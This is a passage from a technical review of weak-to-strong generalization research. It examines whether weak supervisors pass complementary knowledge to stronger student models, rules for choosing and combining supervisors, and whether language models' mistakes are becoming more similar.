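Goel and colleagues also looked for complementary knowledge more directly. They trained the supervisor and the ceiling model on the same true labels, grouped the test items by whether each model was right, and measured the trained student's accuracy in each group.

On average, at least one of the two models is correct on 89.2% of items and the supervisor is correct on 79.2%, so the ceiling model alone is correct on 10.0%. The same subtraction gives 2.9% for the supervisor alone.

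| Which model is right | Approximate share of test items | Trained student's accuracy | Range over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | 97.2% | 96.5–97.6% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10.0% | 71.9% | 67.9–77.2% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% | 34.9–50.2% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% | 10.7–13.8% |

Goel and colleagues attribute the 71.9% to elicitation. The supervisor is wrong on these items, so the student must have used its own abilities to get them right. The student scores 42.2% on the items that the supervisor gets right but the strong model trained on true labels gets wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that these correct answers can only come from complementary knowledge that the supervisor passed on.

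Even if that is correct, the contribution is small. The student answers 42.2% of this group correctly, but the group makes up only 2.9% of the test, so it adds about 1.2 points to the student's accuracy. The items attributed to elicitation add about 7.2 points. These figures are approximate because the shares and the accuracies are separate averages over tasks. Combining all four rows gives an accuracy of 83.9%, compared with the measured 82.5%.

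The two middle groups are also linked, because when the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree on a yes-or-no question, the student's answer has to match one of theirs. It matched the supervisor's on 42.2% of the disagreements where the supervisor was right and on 28.1% of those where the supervisor was wrong. A student that matched the supervisor more often, whether or not the supervisor was right, would score higher on the supposed knowledge transfer and lower on elicitation.

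The per-pair results fit this pattern. Each of the three students, when trained by Phi-2, has its highest accuracy where only the supervisor is right and its lowest where only the ceiling model is right, compared with training by other supervisors. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation between these two accuracies is about −0.89. Much of the difference between pairs in "knowledge transfer" therefore seems to reflect how closely the student follows its supervisor, including when the supervisor is wrong.

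The student sided with the supervisor more often on the examples used for weak-to-strong training than on the test set. On the training examples, it did so in 59% of the disagreements where the supervisor was right and 44% of those where the supervisor was wrong. This 15-point gap is close to the 14-point gap on the test set, so the student's agreement with the supervisor fell by about the same amount on new items whether the supervisor was right or wrong.

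### What a second ceiling model would get right

The inference about complementary knowledge assumes that the strong model could not, on its own, get right the items that the ceiling model gets wrong. But a fine-tuned model makes some mistakes by chance, and a second one trained with another random seed or on other examples would get some of those items right without the supervisor's help. The weak-to-strong student could do the same, since it trained on a different half of the data from the ceiling model.

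Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of predictions changed when they fine-tuned models on true labels from the other half of the data. They use this to explain the student's 12.2% accuracy on items that both models get wrong, and treat accuracy well above that level as evidence of knowledge transfer. But items that both models get wrong are harder than average, so accuracy on them is too low a baseline for items that one of the models can answer.

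The same 10% disagreement rate gives a different baseline. The ceiling model is wrong on 13.7% of items. A second ceiling model with the same accuracy that disagreed with it on 10% of items would be right in half of those disagreements, or 5% of all items, and so would correct about 36% of the first model's mistakes. It should correct a larger share of the mistakes that the small supervisor avoids, because those items are probably easier.

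The 10% figure covers supervisors as well as strong models, and the strong models alone may be more stable. Suppose two strong models disagree on only 5% of items. The second ceiling model would then correct the first one's mistakes on 2.5% of items. If it were right on 12.2% of the items that both the supervisor and the first ceiling model get wrong, as the student was, that would account for 1.3 of the 2.5 points. The other 1.2 would have to come from the 2.9% of items that only the supervisor gets right, so its accuracy on those items would be about 41%. Ordinary variation between training runs could therefore produce nearly all of the 42.2%.

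The calculation doesn't show that it did. The Phi-2 results suggest that the supervisor has some influence, but the group of items also changes with the supervisor. Settling this would require several ceiling models for each strong model and task, so that researchers could select the items that all or most of those ceiling models get wrong. Goel and colleagues did not report such a test.

Earlier work on BERT models shows how much this control can matter. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained 50 models of each of five sizes, using ten pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds each. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, two models of the same size that differed only in fine-tuning seed gave different predictions on about 8% of items, though their accuracies differed by only about 0.1 points.

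When Zhong and colleagues compared one BERT-Large with one BERT-Base, the smaller model was right and the larger wrong on 4.5% of items. After averaging over seeds, they could confirm an advantage for BERT-Base on at least 1.2%. For the much smaller BERT-Mini, the figure was about 4%. Smaller models can therefore be reliably better on some items, but a single pair of models gives a poor estimate of how many. Some of these items also had wrong or debatable labels, so part of the smaller model's advantage came from agreeing with bad labels.

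The higher ceiling of 89.2% has a similar weakness. It counts an item as correct if either of two models is right, so adding almost any second model raises it. Two ceiling models that disagree on 10% of items would reach about 91%. Pairing the ceiling model with a coin toss would give about 93%, because the coin would be right on half of the model's mistakes. No student could reach these figures without knowing which answer to trust on each item. The extra 2.9 points are therefore an upper limit on what the supervisor's answers could add, and do not show how much of that a student could learn.

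### Complementary knowledge in image models

Research outside weak-to-strong training supports the idea that a weaker model can teach a stronger one something. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) compared 466 random pairs from 301 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Even when one model was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the other, about 2% of all images were ones that it classified correctly and the better model got wrong. Random guessing would achieve about 0.1%.

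The weaker model's advantage was concentrated in a few classes, which tended to be related in meaning, and this looks more like expertise than luck. But the comparison was with random guessing, and a second copy of the better model, trained with a new seed, would have been a stricter baseline.

Such knowledge often failed to transfer. When Roth and colleagues trained students on the other model's output probabilities, a standard method called distillation, only 32.5% improved. The rest lost at least as much of what they already knew as they gained. The success rate rose to 92.5% when, for each image, the student learned from either the other model or a frozen copy of itself, whichever gave the correct class a higher probability. Choosing the more confident model instead, which required no true labels, worked about as well.

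These students had already been trained on the full task with true labels, so they had less to gain from elicitation than a student in weak-to-strong training. The result still suggests that a dissimilar supervisor's extra knowledge may be of little use to a student that learns equally from all of the supervisor's labels.

### Replications and matched comparisons

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the correlation between output similarity and weak-to-strong gain. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared supervisors that are equally accurate but differ in their similarity to the student, or supervisors from different model families, on the same language task with the same student.

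Others have reproduced the basic weak-to-strong effect. In *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), EleutherAI, the research group whose code Goel and colleagues used, found consistent gains on 21 language datasets. It reported results for only one model pair, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, so similarity could vary only with the task. Anthropic's automated researchers also worked with a single pair of open models, Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen 3-4B-Base, and searched for better training methods instead of better supervisors.

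*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) varies the model pair in experiments on aligning chatbots. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. If size is a rough guide to similarity, this suggests the opposite of what Goel and colleagues found. But the larger supervisor was presumably also more capable, and the study attributes the improvement to better supervision.

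The per-pair results in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* allow a small comparison of same-family and cross-family pairs, since three of the supervisors come from the same families as the three students. On examples that only the supervisor got right, the students' average accuracy was 41.3% for the three same-family pairs and 40.7% for the six cross-family pairs. On examples that only the ceiling model got right, the averages were 72.6% for same-family pairs and 72.8% for cross-family pairs. Each supervisor and each student counts equally in both averages, so one unusual model can't explain the lack of a difference. Supervisors from another family thus seem to have passed on no more knowledge, and students seem to have copied their mistakes about as often.

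Model family is only a rough proxy for similarity. In a separate comparison of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Goel and colleagues found a CAPA of 0.06 between two Falcon3 base models with different architectures, and 0.01 to 0.04 between base models from different families. After training to follow instructions, the order partly reversed. CAPA was 0.11 between the two Falcon3 models but 0.17 between one of them and a Llama model.

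In the theory for linear heads, equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. Li and Cai cite Goel and colleagues as evidence that such effects matter in practice, but a correlation between tasks cannot establish this. Li and Cai's own experiments are all synthetic and do not show how often accuracy is a poor measure of a real supervisor's value.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results show correlation, not causation. Establishing causation, they write, would require a way to make a model less similar without harming its capabilities, which is an open problem. One possible starting point is the design of *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), which trains pairs of models on datasets or tasks with a controlled amount of overlap and measures how similar their features become. A weak-to-strong version could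 train several supervisors of the same size on data that overlaps to different degrees with the student's. It would still have to match the supervisors' accuracy, since changing their training data can also change how well they perform the task.

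## Choosing among supervisors

Someone choosing a supervisor usually has one student and one task, and wants the trained student to make as few mistakes as possible. A sensible rule considers both how wrong each supervisor is and how much of that error the student will copy. The supervisor least like the student may not be the best choice, because a model can differ from the student simply by being bad at the task.

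### Supervisor error minus misfit

Charikar and colleagues propose training one copy of the student under each supervisor, subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error, and keeping the student with the smallest difference. According to their misfit theorem, this difference is an upper limit on the student's error, apart from the error terms for limited data and imperfect features.

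They tried the rule on their molecular data, with eight small supervisors that differed only in width. These are the averages over three splits of the Lipop dataset, where the task is to predict lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat):

| Supervisor's width | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
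| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The supervisor of width 96 ranks first on both measures. Among the lower-ranked supervisors, the rule puts three neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, but the student errors within each pair differ by at most 0.013, and those errors vary by 0.01 to 0.05 between splits.

The rule worked less well on the other two datasets. On ESOL it again picked the best supervisor, which had width 96. But it ranked the width-12 supervisor fifth, even though that supervisor produced the worst student, with an error of 3.44 compared with 1.39 for the best student. On FreeSolv it picked the width-32 supervisor, whose student had an error of 5.00, while the width-64 supervisor would have given an error of 3.84.

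Choosing the widest supervisor would have done at least as well as the rule on all three datasets. It picks the same supervisor on Lipop and ESOL, and gives an error of 4.78 on FreeSolv. The rank correlation between the rule's score and the student's error is 0.93 on Lipop, 0.64 on ESOL and 0.57 on FreeSolv, while ranking by width gives 0.76, 0.93 and 0.93. Width is an unusually good guide here because the supervisors had the same depth and the same amount of pretraining. The published tables don't list the supervisors' errors separately, so we can't tell from them whether subtracting the misfit works better than choosing the most accurate supervisor.

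### A supervisor that is dissimilar because it is wrong

Charikar and colleagues also suggest looking for supervisors that produce a large misfit. Taken alone, that advice can favor a very poor supervisor, as the three-feature example shows. In that example, the target is $2a+b$, the student has $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is an irrelevant feature that only the supervisor has. Suppose one candidate outputs $3c$, which carries no information about the task. Its error is $4+1+9=14$. The student can't reproduce any of this output, so it learns to always output zero, which gives it an error of 5.

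For the useless supervisor, the misfit and the gain are both 9, far larger than for any supervisor considered earlier, and the PGR is 0.64. A much better supervisor, $2a+0.71c$, has a gain of only 0.5 and a PGR of 0.33, but its student's error is 1. Subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error ranks the two correctly, giving 5 for the useless supervisor and 1 for the good one.

Output similarity has the same weakness. A supervisor that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has an error consistency of about zero with every model, so ranking supervisors by low similarity would put it above most real ones. If the student somehow ignored the coin's answers and stayed at its starting accuracy of 75%, it would score 25 points higher than its supervisor without having improved.

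Accuracy alone isn't enough either, because a supervisor's errors can be large without harming the student. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. In their simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were not.

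### Spending a few labels on the students

Calculating error minus misfit requires true labels, because the supervisor's error is measured against them. But anyone with labelled examples can test the trained students on them directly, and so measure the students' error instead of an upper limit on it. The rule is mainly useful when the supervisors' errors are known from an earlier test and no labelled examples are left for testing the students.

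A direct comparison may need fewer labels than one would expect. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the outputs of two trained students and $f$ the truth. Li and Cai use the fact that the difference between their squared errors is

$$\mathbb{E}(s_1-f)^2-\mathbb{E}(s_2-f)^2=\mathbb{E}\,s_1^2-\mathbb{E}\,s_2^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\,(s_1-s_2)\big].$$

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the first two terms on the right. Only the last term depends on the true labels, and inputs on which the students agree add nothing to it.

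On a yes-or-no task, two students' accuracy can be compared by labelling only items on which they disagree. Suppose they give different answers on 8% of a large unlabelled set, and someone labels a random sample of 100 of those items. If the first student is right on 60 of them and the second on 40, the first is more accurate by about $0.08\times(0.6-0.4)$, or 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the 100 items were drawn from the whole set instead, the standard error would be 2.8 points, too large to tell the students apart.

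The number of labels required grows with the number of candidates, but not with the number of features in the student. For linear students, Li and Cai prove that $n$ labels are enough to choose weights for combining $m$ supervisors with an expected loss, compared with the best possible weights, of at most

$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n},$$

where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. With five supervisors, 400 labels and $v^2=1$, the expected loss is at most 0.01. A linear head with thousands of features would usually need far more labels than that to learn the task directly.

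If labels are scarce and another language model grades the students, it may favor those that make mistakes similar to its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

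In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%. In weak-to-strong training, a judge that resembles one of the supervisors could therefore favour the student that copied the most mistakes from that supervisor.

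### What each score needs

Training a student under every candidate supervisor can take a lot of compute. Xue and colleagues tested 28 supervisors for one 7-billion-parameter student, which meant fine-tuning that student 28 times. A score that takes less compute could narrow the list first.

| Score | True labels | Access to the supervisor | Student training run for each candidate | What it predicts |
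|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | A labelled sample | Answers | No | The student's final accuracy, roughly |
| Misfit | None | Outputs | Yes | The gain over the supervisor, if the student can represent the task |
| Supervisor's error minus misfit | A labelled sample | Outputs | Yes | An approximate upper limit on the student's final error |
| Xue and colleagues' score | None, except to tune its settings | Internal features | No | The order of the students' final errors |
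| CAPA with the untrained student | A labelled sample | Answer probabilities | No, but the student needs a starting head | The gain over the student's start, mostly across tasks |
| Students' accuracy on labelled items | A labelled sample | None beyond the training labels | Yes | The student's final accuracy |

The two scores that compare models before training lead to opposite choices of supervisor. CAPA favours supervisors whose mistakes differ from the student's, while the score of Xue and colleagues favours supervisors whose main features cover the student's. The evidence for choosing a supervisor by the Xue score is stronger, because Xue and colleagues varied the supervisor while keeping the student and task fixed, whereas the correlation between CAPA and gain came mostly from differences between tasks.

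A reasonable procedure is to drop the clearly inaccurate candidates, then use the feature score to shorten the list if the supervisors' internal features are available. The final step is to train a student under each of the few remaining supervisors and compare those students on labelled disagreements. CAPA could break ties between equally accurate supervisors, though nobody has shown that it works for this.

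### Using several supervisors together

It may not be necessary to choose just one supervisor. Charikar and colleagues suggest that a student trained by an ensemble of supervisors might achieve a gain close to the sum of their individual misfits. They did not test this, and it can't hold in general, because the gain can never exceed the supervisor's error.

Suppose three supervisors each have an error of 1, of which the student would copy 0.6 and drop 0.4 as misfit. The misfits add up to 1.2, more than the total error of any one supervisor. If the supervisors' errors are independent and the student trains on the average of their outputs, both parts of the error shrink to a third, so the averaged labels have an error of 0.33 and the student has an error of 0.2. The student gains 0.8 over a single supervisor, but only 0.13 over the averaged labels.

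An ensemble of supervisors helps by reducing the errors that the student would copy, since the student would drop the others anyway. If the three supervisors make the same errors in the features they share with the student, and differ only in features the student lacks, the student's error stays at 0.6, and adding more supervisors like them would not lower it. The supervisors in an ensemble therefore need to make different errors in the features they share with the student.

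Li and Cai turn this into an exact condition for adding another supervisor to a weighted average. The new supervisor helps if the average product of its copied error and the current ensemble's copied error is smaller than the ensemble's mean squared copied error. A poor supervisor can meet this condition. One whose mean squared copied error is four times the ensemble's still helps if the correlation between the two copied errors is below 0.5, though it should get a small weight.

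The best weights also depend on the student. Suppose one supervisor's only error is $a$, which the student copies, and another's is $0.2b+2c$, of which the student copies only $0.2b$. The supervisors' squared errors are 1 and 4.04. The standard method for combining forecasts minimises the error of the average itself, so it would give the first supervisor 80% of the weight, and the student's squared error would be 0.64. The best weights for the student give the second supervisor 96%, which reduces the student's squared error to 0.04. Li and Cai prove that, at least for linear students, the standard weights can produce an error any number of times larger than the best weights do.

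### Tests of ensembles and weighted supervisors

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, built an ensemble by boosting, a method that trains models one after another and directs each new one towards its predecessors' mistakes. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B on multiple-choice questions with true answers. After each round, they increased the weight of the answer tokens (words or parts of words) that the latest copy had got wrong, and they stopped after at most five rounds. If a copy's weighted error is $\epsilon$ and the model's error before fine-tuning is $\epsilon_0$, the copy's vote has the weight

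$$\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}-\log\frac{1-\epsilon_0}{\epsilon_0},$$

which is positive only if fine-tuning improved on the original model. To label a new question, the copies combine their probabilities for each token of the answer in turn.

The student was Qwen2.5-7B. It trained on the ensemble's labels and also on the supervisors' original labelled questions, which the procedure of Burns and colleagues leaves out. These are the accuracies on questions similar to the training data:

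| Dataset | One supervisor | Its student | Ensemble | Its student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| QuaRTz (cause and effect) | 81.3% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 61.7% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 65.9% |

The ensemble's students were 2 to 3 points more accurate than students with one supervisor. In six further tests on harder questions or another dataset, the improvement ranged from 1.0 to 3.9 points. A student with one supervisor beat the same strong model trained only on the original labelled questions by 0.7 and 1.5 points on the first two datasets in the table and matched it on the third. The ensemble's student beat that model by 2.7, 4.6 and 2.1 points on the three datasets.

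The gain over the supervisor, however, fell on all three datasets in the table, for example from 2.7 to 1.7 points on ARC, because the ensemble improved more than its student did. A researcher who judged the method by this gain would have rejected it.

The experiment doesn't show that different errors were the cause, since the ensemble was also more accurate than the single supervisor. A single supervisor as accurate as the ensemble would be the right control. The ensemble's members also started from the same pretrained model, so the results don't show what supervisors with different pretraining would add. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains from an earlier ensemble method (Sang et al., 2024) as limited.

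Another approach is to learn how much weight to give each supervisor while the student trains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the test data differs from the training data. In these cases, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, learns the supervisors' weights together with the student's parameters. They report that it beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted image, text and preference tasks, and matched or beat them on unshifted ones. RAVEN gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. This gives some support for using accuracy as a guide, but it doesn't show whether the weights also took account of which errors the student would copy.

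Supervisors can also specialise. Liu and Alahi (2024) replace a single generalist supervisor with a mixture of specialists. The difficulty is deciding which specialist should label each input. Suppose two supervisors are each 90% accurate on their own half of the topics and 60% on the other half, so each is 75% accurate overall. If every question goes to the right specialist, the labels are 90% accurate, but if a fifth go to the wrong one, accuracy drops to 84%. Random assignment gives 75%, however different the specialists are.

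Selection can also be applied to a single supervisor's labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) give each label a trust score and train the student only on labels that score well. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, their students matched and sometimes surpassed students trained on true labels. The trained student can then supervise the next one. If these results hold more widely, knowing where a supervisor is reliable may matter more than finding one unlike the student.

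### Are dissimilar supervisors becoming scarce?

Preferring dissimilar supervisors helps little if capable models all make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested whether mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, using the published answers of 130 language models to two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. Excluding models from the same developer avoids counting similarity that arises when a developer builds one model from another.

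Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both sets and within individual subjects. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues examined Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

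Part of the rise could come from confidence, because CAPA is lower when models are unsure. If a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0.32 when it puts a probability of 0.8 on each answer it chooses, and 0.78 when it puts 0.95. More capable models could therefore look more alike just because they are more confident. However, Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

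Wrong answer keys are another possible cause, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the keys on a yes-or-no test are wrong and two models make independent mistakes. Their error consistency is about 0.01 if each model's true accuracy is 60%, 0.03 at 70%, and 0.25 at 90%. It is higher for accurate models because many of the mistakes counted against them are correct answers marked wrong. Wrong keys are therefore a more serious problem for repeating the study with today's best models than for the original result.

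Even if the trend is real, it doesn't directly describe weak-to-strong pairs. The main analysis compares models of similar accuracy, while a supervisor and its student are usually far apart. The trend bears more directly on ensembles, whose members may well be about equally good. Li and Cai cite a 2026 paper by Kohli, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, on how correlated errors undermine panels of language models that act as judges. In general, if $m$ equally good models have errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

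$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine models are worth only two when the correlation is about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of models is worth more than 2.3.

Models' features may be converging as well. Goel and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that image models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, and also align more closely with those of language models. How much this matters for weak-to-strong training depends on how similarity is measured. CKA, for instance, can miss fainter features and overstate the similarity of wide models. Models with nearly the same features can also make different mistakes.

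Convergence between supervisors and students wouldn't necessarily make the trained student worse. If supervisors become more like strong students by learning better features for the task, the gain may shrink while the final model improves, as in the Gaussian example of Xue and colleagues. Convergence does harm if models come to share features irrelevant to the task, because the student can then copy errors it would otherwise have dropped.
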